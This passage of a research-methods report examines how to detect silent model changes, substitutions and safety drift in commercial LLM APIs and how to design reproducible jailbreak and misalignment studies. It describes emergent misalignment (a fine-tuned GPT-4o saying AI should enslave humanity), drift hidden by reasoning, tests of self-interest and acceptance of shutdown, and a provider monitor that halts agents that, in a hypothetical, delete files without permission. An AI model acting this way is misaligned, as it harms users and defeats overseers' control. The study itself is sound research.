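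Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, roughly a thirtieth of what the kernel test costs for similar accuracy. In 23 days of testing on 53 live endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, which hosts open models, confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. This confirmed change is better evidence than the unconfirmed alarms in the earlier study.

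The method requires access to the first token the model generates. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, and would probably also fail on closed models that always use hidden reasoning.

### Fingerprinting with fixed questions

The tests described so far can detect a change but can't identify which model is answering. LLMmap, the fingerprint test from the reseller audit, can name a likely model after eight fixed questions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

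Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of a fingerprint test and a kernel test on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. The kernel test wrongly flagged the advertised model 4.67% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.67% of the time, probably because related models can give very similar answers.

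Even low error rates can produce many false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 endpoints serve the wrong model. With these error rates, the fingerprint test would flag about 4.75 of those 5 and 2.85 of the 95 that serve the right model, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for fingerprinting when checking which model a service is running. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that one reseller seemed to be serving as GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.9% on GPQA, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, at 3.3% against 14.4%. A researcher who checked the reseller with GPQA alone would have had no reason to suspect a substitution.

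Fingerprint tests are also unsuited to detecting drift within one snapshot. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* points out that they average over the variation within a model. A researcher who relies on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 already knows roughly which model it is, and needs to know whether the service still runs it as it did last month. A fingerprint test becomes less useful for this as it gets better at ignoring such variation.

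### Allowing for honest differences in settings

When the reference is a local copy, tests that detect every small difference also reject honest hosts whose settings differ from the copy's. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for such differences and is designed to detect hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model.

The test assumes that a setting shifts all of a host's answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stay strange under any setting. The researcher first runs the claimed model over each answer and computes its surprisal at every token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. She compares this with the surprisal the model would expect on average:

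z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the model wrote an answer itself, z should be close to zero and rarely above 3. The expected surprisal depends on the temperature, which she does not know, so she chooses the temperature that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. She then counts how many answers still score above 3.

Mei and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found a count that the model's batches exceeded at most 5% of the time. They used the highest count as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

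In simulated audits of 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the test wrongly flagged each endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it also detected at least 69% of constructed mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from a substitute, in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The test needs only one answer per prompt, and an audit cost less than 16 cents plus a few minutes on a graphics processor.

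When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the kernel and rank tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither test detected any of the 10% mixtures they tried. They used their own adaptations of both tests and gave the kernel test only two API answers per prompt. A separate check with ten answers per prompt also detected nothing, so the small number of answers probably doesn't explain the result.

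The new test has limits too. With long answers, it almost never detected when Qwen's developer served the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm does not prove that the host has swapped the model.

This tolerance is a problem for jailbreak research, because a host that quietly halves the temperature could pass the test even though that change can make the same weights look far more resistant to repeated attacks. The test is useful for deciding whether a host is cheating its customers, but safety results from two hosts that pass may still not be comparable.

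The access that each test needs decides whether it can work on a closed model:

| Test | What the researcher needs | Possible on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance | Answers from both systems | Yes, with saved or official answers as the reference |
| Rank test | The model's weights | No |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities from the API | Only where the provider returns them |
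| Border inputs | The first token of output | Yes, unless the API hides it |
| Fingerprinting | Answers from a list of known models | Yes |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | No |

### Testing for changes in safety behaviour

All of these tests look for any change at all. A safety researcher usually wants to know whether the service has become more or less likely to refuse, deceive or flatter, which requires questions about those traits. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, suggests a simple measure for a fixed set of prompts:

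D = share of prompts for which the type of outcome has changed

The type of outcome might be "answers" or "refuses". Opposite changes do not cancel in D, as with the test items that switched when the date changed. D cannot reveal a change in an answer's content. If a model that used to answer a medical question safely now answers it dangerously, the outcome type is still "answers" and D does not change.

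D is also above zero when nothing has changed. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a prompt that the model refuses half the time, and almost 10% for one that it refuses 5% of the time. Without a null test, a researcher could mistake this disagreement for an update.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run on 20 separate days, has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequential test, which examines results as they arrive while controlling the overall false-positive rate. The test also has a tolerance setting, so an auditor can ignore changes too small to matter. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, a few hundred prompts were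 enough to detect a change.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Most studies of drift report a change in some rate without stating the smallest change they could have detected. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats the test like a laboratory scale, which a careful user trusts only after checking that its readings are consistent and match known weights.

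The instrument has three sets of questions. The first tests for self-interest: whether the model accepts more resources or autonomy than its task needs. The second tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not. Kaplan tested two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

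For the null test, every version of each model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points in one direction or the other, and these differences averaged close to zero. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate. The labelling model caused 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve the measurement more than using a better labelling model would.

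Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. This comparison was necessary because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

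He defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the instrument would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

This was about 3 points in the best case, which was the self-interest set for Qwen with reasoning on. Qwen's answers varied little there because it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. For Llama, and for Qwen without reasoning, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, the set closest to jailbreak research, it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could become noticeably easier to misuse without setting off an alarm.

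The most striking result came from switching off Qwen's reasoning. The table shows how much less often each version gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of the training data | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
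| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The version with 75% harmful data was 30 points worse than the version with none when reasoning was off, but indistinguishable from it when reasoning was on. Switching reasoning on or off did not change the weights, and the model's internal activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful data rose. In a further experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift in the 75% version.

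The model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and it rarely produced misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that its original safety training can take effect again when it reasons. Reasoning also made every version more aligned, which left less room for differences to show and may explain part of the effect.

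The result of a drift test run through an API can therefore depend on a setting that the provider controls. If a model had hidden drift of this kind, a change like Anthropic's lower default reasoning setting in Claude Code could reveal it overnight, and a researcher might conclude that the company had just updated the weights.

Kaplan did not test any closed models or real provider updates. The best-case figure of 3 points is also hard to reach on a commercial service. When he ran an unmodified model on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points, and an API customer cannot control which server handles her requests. A 3-point change is therefore probably not enough to show drift, even if it is statistically significant.

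A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven traits, fully harmful training lowered the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

### How many prompts a test needs

The same reasoning shows how many prompts a researcher needs to detect a change in a refusal rate. If the rate moves from p₁ to p₂, and she sends a fresh set of independent prompts on each date, the number per date is about

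n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 is the square of Kaplan's 2.8. It corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. For a move from 10% to 15%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

and for a move from 10% to 20%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 200

A researcher who wants to detect a change half as large needs more than three times as many prompts. With 100 prompts per date, the size of the JailbreakBench set in the reseller audit, she could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 25%.

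Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Kaplan gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Although the rate more than doubles, detecting the change takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Studies of misalignment often report rates this low from a few questions, so many of the changes they describe could be noise.

The prompts also have to be independent. Six wordings of one question provide less information than six different questions, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. In Kaplan's data, this overlap multiplied the variance by up to three, which could raise the number of prompts needed from 680 to about 2,000.

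Sending the same prompts on both dates can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% because 7.5% of prompts switch from an answer to a refusal and 2.5% switch the other way. The other 90% add no noise to the comparison, so about 310 prompts are enough to detect the change. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently the model responds to each prompt, which a null test can measure.

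### What a test result leaves open

A rejected null hypothesis means that something has changed, but the cause could be the weights, the added prompt, a filter or the serving settings. The data occasionally contain a clue. On one endpoint that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team monitored, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Most of the team's other alarms gave no such clue.

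Measuring both refusals of harmful requests and the log-probabilities after "x" can help narrow down what changed. If refusals jump while the log-probabilities stay the same, a new filter is more likely than new weights, because new weights would probably have changed the log-probabilities too. This is not certain, because a provider can apply a small set of extra weights only to flagged requests. If both measurements change, new weights, a new hidden prompt and new hardware are all still possible.

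A test can detect only changes that affect the responses to its prompts. The letter "x" and the opening of a Wikipedia article are unlikely to trigger a filter for weapons or hacking, so a provider could make such a filter much stricter without affecting either test. Safety researchers therefore need some prompts from the area they study, even though these may lead to account warnings or restrictions. A provider could also recognise a test prompt that arrives every hour and treat it differently, although Chauvin and Le Merrer's team argue that being caught doing so would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

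The result also applies only to the period of the test, and a test can miss a change that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error had an initial rate of 0.8%. At that rate, a sample of 200 requests would include one or two affected requests on average, and about one sample in five would include none.

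## Pinned versions, access records and study design

An external test can show that a service has changed, but it can't repair an experiment that was running at the time. Researchers do better to plan for changes. They can request the most stable version the provider offers and design the experiment so that an update affects all conditions alike.

### What pinning a version fixes

To pin a version, a researcher names a snapshot instead of an alias in each request. This fixes only the weights, and the provider can still change the rest of the service.

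Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. Readers can easily mistake this for a promise about the whole service, because the exceptions come further down the same page.

Results also apply to one snapshot rather than to a model family. OpenAI has told developers to expect the same messages to work differently on two snapshots of one model, such as the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. A jailbreak tuned on one may work less well on the other even if OpenAI did not try to block it.

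Pinning does not preserve the settings a caller can choose, either. In its API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which restrict the model to its more probable tokens. Requests that include them now return an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Older API versions still accept them for older models. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. Many researchers set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness. Those who no longer can will need several answers to each prompt for equally precise results.

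### Retirement

A snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it, and the rules differ between companies.

| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | Names that move | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Aliases such as chat-latest | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Rejected |
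| Anthropic | Full model IDs, with or without a date | Short names of models before the 4.6 generation | 60 days | Rejected |
| Google (Gemini API) | "Stable" names, such as gemini-3.5-flash | Names containing "latest" | 2 weeks for previews | Sometimes sent to a newer model |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the last two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4o seems to be a generally available model, but OpenAI gave only three months' notice and did not explain the shorter period in its announcement.

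Even the full notice period can be too short for academic work. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If a team submitted a paper about that model in September and the reviewers asked for another experiment in December, the team could no longer run it on Anthropic's API.

Several studies described earlier can no longer be repeated. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, the March version in the study of prime numbers. That version had been available for three years, much longer than the few months that Narayanan and Kapoor described. OpenAI scheduled the June version to shut down on 23 October 2026. In 2026 it also shut down both aliases that Kirgis and colleagues used to compare ChatGPT with the API.

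A model can remain available after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their cloud platforms, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there, though with different software around it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies", and has committed to preserving the models' weights.

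### A dated version that Google redirected

A provider can also put a different model behind a dated name before retiring it. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview, 05-06, and redirected the old name to that model. On 26 June it redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro. Google scheduled the 03-25 name to shut down on 2 December. The name therefore worked for about eight months, but it led to the original model for only the first 32 days.

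Google announced the first switch in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, which told developers that they did not have to do anything to get the improved model. That is convenient for someone running an application, but a researcher who had pinned a dated version to prevent such changes would have had to read the announcement to learn of the switch. In a forum thread titled *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the newer preview's answers had become worse and asked whether Google had silently redirected it. A reply confirmed the redirect.

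Two model names with the same date did not work the same way. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported on 7 May that the free experimental version, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, still returned its own name in the modelVersion response field. Another user explained that Google had redirected only the paid preview.

Google promises less for previews than for stable releases, but it has also redirected stable model names. It says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated that model and began sending its requests to gemini-3.6-flash. On the same day, it redirected gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash.

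The Gemini 2.5 models followed soon after. On 18 September Google limited them to customers who had already used them, so a team that had not could no longer replicate a published result. Google said then that the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-flash have gone to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. Anyone who now repeats Zhang and colleagues' reseller audit with its original script would get a "Gemini 2.5 Flash" baseline produced by gemini-3.5-flash-lite.

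An error would be much better for research than a redirect, because the script stops and the researcher learns that the model is gone. After a redirect, the script keeps running and records believable numbers under the retired model's name. Google's cloud platform typically returns a 404 ("not found") error for a retired model, according to Google's *model versions*.

### A record for each request

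Researchers can often trace such problems later if they save enough information with each answer. Most of the items below are already in the request or the response, so saving them takes a few lines of code.

| What to save | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Time of the request, in UTC | Whether the request came before or after a known update or fault |
| Endpoint, region and API version | Which company and platform handled the request |
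| Model name requested and model name returned | Whether an alias moved or the provider redirected the request |
| Backend identifier, if the API offers one | Whether the serving setup changed under the same name |
| Full prompt as sent, including the system prompt and tool descriptions | Whether two runs used the same text |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Whether a difference could come from the settings |
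| Stop or refusal reason, and any error message | Whether a filter or the model refused |
| Fallback events | Which model wrote the answer |
| Raw output | Whether another judge or scoring rule would give a different result |

The returned model name is the provider's label, not proof of which weights ran. It is still worth saving, because a mismatch with the requested name is a clear warning. If the names match, the researcher should also check the provider's changelog for the days of the experiment. Token counts are also easy to record, and they helped Parikh show that a host was serving Gemma under the name Llama.

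The endpoint matters because the same model can reach customers by several routes. Amazon serves some Claude models under names that begin with "us." or "global.", depending on which group of data centres may handle the request. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, customers on Amazon's platform were far less likely to get a bad answer than Anthropic's direct customers. If a paper names only "Claude Sonnet 4", readers can't tell which route its data came through.

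Researchers should keep these records on their own computers. OpenAI let developers store prompts on its servers and call them by an identifier, but scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. After that date, a team that had saved only a prompt's identifier would be unable to look up the text it had sent. OpenAI also announced the end of its platform for running evaluations.

When researchers use a closed service, the only part of the prompt they can save is the messages they sent, because the provider may add text afterwards. Researchers who run an open model can save the complete prompt the model receives, including any date the chat template adds.

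Of all the records, researchers may be most tempted to discard the raw output once they have a score, but it is also the hardest to replace because nobody can generate it again after the provider retires the model. Raw output from jailbreak research may contain dangerous instructions, but a team can keep those passages private and still publish the time, model names, settings and stop reason for every request.

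### What guidelines ask for and what papers report

Published guidelines already ask for part of this record. Baltes, Angermeir, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, require researchers to report the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the experiments. They also ask for prompts and interaction logs, and recommend an open model as a baseline. None of these requests is specific to software engineering.

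Some of the studies described earlier make further requests. Zahran and colleagues want researchers to fix, log and report the date in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask authors to disclose where their endpoint comes from and to verify it where they can. They are concerned about papers that credit results to a named model when neither authors nor readers can check which model answered. They do not treat using an unofficial reseller as misconduct in itself, since some researchers have no affordable or legal access to the official service. Kaplan asks researchers to report the reasoning setting and recommends running safety tests with reasoning both on and off, because reasoning hid most of the drift in his experiment.

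Even together, these requests leave out much of what a filter or a fallback does. A jailbreak paper could state the model version, date, prompts and temperature, and readers still couldn't tell how many of its refusals came from a classifier.

There is little evidence on how well papers comply. Of the 16 papers that Zahran and colleagues found to omit the date in the prompt, 10 did report the temperature or greedy decoding. Those papers all used open models, and the sample is small. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025). They began with 86 papers from two software engineering conferences, of which 18 used OpenAI's services and came with code or data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run again, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them.

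Thirteen of the 18 attempts failed because materials were missing, so nobody could test whether the model had changed. Better records would have prevented many of those failures. The other five had usable materials but still gave different results, and model updates are one of several possible causes. Safety research may have either problem more or less often than software engineering does.

### Interleaving and control prompts

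Records help researchers explain a change after it has happened. A good design can keep the change from distorting the comparison at all.

Suppose a researcher compares attack A with attack B, using 200 requests for each, and both work 40% of the time. After the first day, the provider tightens a filter and the success rate of both falls to 20%. If she tests A on the first day and B on the second, A scores 40% and B scores 20%, so A looks twice as effective. If she sends half of each attack's requests each day, in random order, both score 30% and she correctly finds no difference.

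To use this method, called interleaving, she can send both versions of each harmful request within a few minutes of each other, in random order. In studies of long conversations, it is better to randomise whole conversations, because a routing fault can affect every turn of a conversation. She should also plot the results over time, because the 30% in the example describes neither day's service. With timestamps, she could report the 40% and the 20% separately.

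Interleaving protects only against changes that affect all conditions in the same way, so it would not help with a safeguard like the hidden weakening in the first version of Fable 5. It also can't prevent account restrictions, so a team planning to send thousands of harmful requests should agree on the work with the provider first.

Control prompts are a fixed set of prompts, separate from the study's main comparison, that a researcher repeats throughout the study to check whether the service is stable. She might send 100 of them at the start and end of every session. Prompts that the model always refuses cannot reveal a stricter filter, so the set should include some borderline prompts from the area of the study that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. She should run a null test on the set before the study begins.

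A second model can also serve as a control, as chatgpt-4o-latest did for Kirgis and colleagues. An open-weight model on the researcher's own computer is more reliable, since its weights cannot change without her knowledge. If both models' scores change, the problem is in her scripts, judge or software versions. If only the commercial model's score changes, she can look for the cause at the provider.

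### Rerunning the old baseline

Many papers compare a new method with a number copied from an older paper. This saves money, but it counts the effects of any changes to the service in the meantime as effects of the new method.

Suppose a team publishes a jailbreak in March that works on 50% of harmful requests. In June, a second team tests a new attack using the same requests and model name, and it works on 30%. The new attack seems 20 points worse, but when the second team reruns the old attack in June, it works on only 25%.

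| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 50% | 25% |
| New attack | Not tested | 30% |

The apparent difference between the attacks combines two things:

new in June − old in March = (new in June − old in June) + (old in June − old in March)

30 − 50 = (30 − 25) + (25 − 50)

−20 = 5 − 25

The new attack is 5 points better than the old one, and the service has become 25 points more resistant to the old one. Without the rerun, the team might have abandoned a slightly better method. Skipping the rerun is more dangerous in research on defences. A team that tested a useless new defence in June and compared the result with March's 50% could have credited the defence with the whole 25-point fall.

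The size of the test matters too. With 100 requests per attack, the 5-point lead has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 25-point fall is almost four times its standard error. The team would have good evidence that something changed between March and June but hardly any that its attack is better. To detect a 5-point lead reliably, it would need about 1,250 separate requests for each attack. Testing both attacks on the same requests would reduce that number, to about 460 if the attacks had different outcomes on 15% of requests.

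Real evaluations are often less precise than such calculations suggest. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, even the 25-point fall would be only about 1.5 to 2.3 times its true standard error.

The cause of the fall may also lie outside the service. If a commercial model judged which answers were harmful, that model may also have changed between March and June. The second team can check this by having the June judge grade the March answers, but only if the first team saved them. If it again rates about half of them harmful, the judge has stayed stable. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge grades both sides of a comparison, except where a change falls entirely within its blind spots.

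The rerun also does not show which attack was better in March. The old attack had been public for three months by June, and the provider may have trained the model against it, while the new attack was still unknown. The new attack could have scored 60% in March, or 35%. If the model name was an alias and the March snapshot is still available, the team can run both attacks on it to get the missing March score. Otherwise the team should limit its claim to June.

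### Emergent misalignment in closed and open models

Researchers can also protect a study by testing the same idea on open-weight models, where no provider can add hidden prompts or filters or make unannounced updates. Research on emergent misalignment is a good example of what such tests can settle.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same code had little effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

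The teaching condition ruled out the explanation that any fine-tuning through OpenAI's service makes a model misbehave. But a customer uploads data and gets back a model name, without seeing the weights or every detail of the training. The provider might, for example, have processed the two datasets differently, and outsiders could not exclude this by repeating the experiment on the same service.

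In the experiments on open models, researchers ran the training themselves. The original team tested open models too, and others followed. Kaplan's summary of this work includes a study by Dickson (2025), who trained nine open models on insecure code. The trained models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the same models without the training. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with smaller sets of harmful medical and financial advice, and Kaplan used their medical data to cause drift in his own two models.

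These replications show that training on narrowly harmful data can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, even without a hidden prompt, a filter or an undisclosed step at OpenAI. Open weights also let researchers look for the cause inside the model, which the fine-tuning service doesn't allow.

The replications do not explain why the effect is so large in GPT-4o, where the 20% rate is about 30 times Dickson's 0.68%. GPT-4o may be more susceptible because it is more capable, or OpenAI's training method may have strengthened the effect. Differences in the questions and the grading could also account for part of the gap. Chua and colleagues (2025), whom Kaplan also cites, found much weaker effects in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. This fits the idea that the effect is stronger in larger models, but it can't show what happens in a closed model of unknown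 size.

A failed replication would have been harder to interpret than these successes. In the original study, Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected by the insecure code. Someone who tested only those models might have concluded that the effect was peculiar to OpenAI's service. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) later found that bad medical advice did make Qwen 2.5 7B misaligned, so its resistance depended on the training data. Failure to reproduce an effect in one open model is therefore weak evidence against a finding from a closed one.

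Outside researchers will soon be unable to investigate the remaining questions on GPT-4o itself. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. It shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they came from, so the last versions of GPT-4o with this training will become unavailable on 14 January. Google ended tuning on its Gemini API in May 2025. Researchers will still be able to study the general effect on open models, but no outsider will be able to repeat the measurement that produced the 20% figure.

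### Whether closed models belong in science

Some researchers doubt that results like this should count at all. Anna Rogers argued in her essay *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that a model cannot be a required baseline for research papers unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. A more radical position would be to exclude findings about closed models from science, on the grounds that other scientists cannot catch a mistake if nobody outside the company can inspect the model and the company can withdraw it on 60 days' notice.

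Rogers's narrower claim is convincing. A reviewer who insists on a comparison with the latest commercial model is asking for a number that may be meaningless a year later and that some researchers can't afford or legally obtain. The objection also holds for claims about causes inside a model. If a paper's only evidence that a training method reduces deception is a comparison of two commercial releases, the releases could have differed in too many other ways to support the claim.

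But safety research would lose a lot by excluding every finding about closed models. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was public for a few days and available only through OpenAI, so such a rule would have barred outside research on it while people were using it. Emergent misalignment might have been discovered later, because the striking 20% rate appeared in GPT-4o, while the effect in many open models was small enough to overlook. If scientists studied only open models, most of what the public knew about the strongest systems would come from the companies that sell them.

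Other sciences accept observations that nobody can repeat. Astronomers cannot rerun a supernova, for example, but they publish their recordings so that others can check the analysis. Evidence about closed models is somewhat weaker, because many observatories can watch the same supernova independently, and a company can change its service after reading a paper about it. Even so, a finding about a closed model can reasonably count as an observation of a named service on stated dates, if the researchers share enough of the record for others to reanalyse it. Broader claims, such as that a weakness is common to language models, need support from tests on open-weight models.

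Some of these observations may become repeatable again. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available, though it has set no date. Researchers who have kept their old prompts and the answers could then rerun the prompts on the original weights and compare the results.

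## What providers disclose and what they could disclose

Researchers can save only what a provider returns or publishes. The table compares four companies, as of late 2026, on five kinds of disclosure that matter for safety research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | General rules in the Model Spec, but not the text it inserts in the API | One version of the core prompt for its apps; nothing for the API | None known | Prompts for the Grok chatbot, not always complete; model cards mention a safety prefix in the API |
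| Change log | Models, aliases, features and some faults | Models, features and billing | Releases, retirements and redirects | Release notes and a public history of prompt edits |
| Model that answered | A model name | A model name, which changes after a fallback | A model version | A model name and a backend fingerprint |
| Reason for a block | Error codes, some for a specific risk | A stop reason, usually with one of five categories | An error code giving the kind of block | Unclear |
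| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, depending on the model | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews | Unclear |

The xAI column is the least certain, because part of it rests on a third party's description of the company's API.

### Gaps in what companies publish

Published system prompts mostly help people who study chat products. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the company's web, desktop and mobile apps, and updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. A researcher who pastes the published prompt into an API request can therefore imitate only some of the app's chats.

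Change logs can be very useful or nearly useless, even at one company. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Both models were only three days old, so researchers could easily work out which results to distrust. But when OpenAI updated its chat-latest alias on 7 October, it did not describe any change in behaviour. A researcher tracking sycophancy would have known when to repeat her test, but not whether OpenAI had tried to change the behaviour she was measuring.

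Some entries matter for research even though the company wrote them for other reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 3 November that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as Claude's. Such watermarks usually work by slightly changing how the sampling code picks tokens, which doesn't require changing the weights. Text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the request sets an unusual temperature, so a researcher who compares two temperatures on that model could also be comparing watermarked and unwatermarked text.

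Changes to filters are the largest gap in disclosure. The same release notes for August 2026 cover price changes, new software libraries and a redesigned session viewer. They omit the update that cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%, which Anthropic announced in a separate article. A researcher who checked only the release notes could have seen refusals fall that month and concluded that the model had become more willing to discuss biology.

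Anthropic's refusal categories are more informative than a bare error, but the company warns that the wording of the accompanying explanation can change, so a script should not rely on it. Anthropic's billing gives an indirect indication of how accurate the refusals are. Since September it has charged for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common in that category. Anthropic publishes no false positive rates for these four categories.

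A researcher who reads only part of a response can miss which model answered, even when the response names it. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's servers keep a record of the switch for about an hour and may send later requests straight to the fallback model. These responses contain no marker for a switch, because no model refused that turn, but the model name and the usage record still show which model answered. The servers identify a conversation by its content, so repeated samples of one prompt may not be independent tests of the classifier.

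Some of OpenAI's model aliases for cybersecurity work point to different models depending on the customer's approved access, and OpenAI notes that this can change. Two teams could therefore report results for the same alias on the same day after testing different models.

### A monitor that can end an experiment

OpenAI's documentation for misalignment monitoring, a new kind of safeguard introduced with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, shows how much detail a researcher may need. The monitoring checks agents' work for signs that the model has seriously misread its instructions, and can end the conversation. The API then returns the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", and OpenAI says nobody can resume the conversation.

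A monitor that stops agents before they do harm is valuable for customers, but it could distort a study of misalignment. Suppose a researcher runs 100 agents and counts how many delete files without permission. If the monitor stops ten runs before the deletion, and she discards runs that end in an error, she loses the cases she was looking for. With the error code, she can report those ten separately.

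The monitor's coverage depends on the interface. OpenAI lists three cases:

- It monitors requests through its Responses API that use certain ways of preserving a conversation, and can stop them.
- It monitors other requests through the Responses API and can send alerts, but does not stop the conversation automatically.
- It does not apply this monitor to the older Chat Completions API, though other safety checks still run there.

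OpenAI's help centre describes only the first group as monitored, so the two accounts differ on whether the second group is. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the Responses API, so most studies of agents will fall into one of the first two groups.

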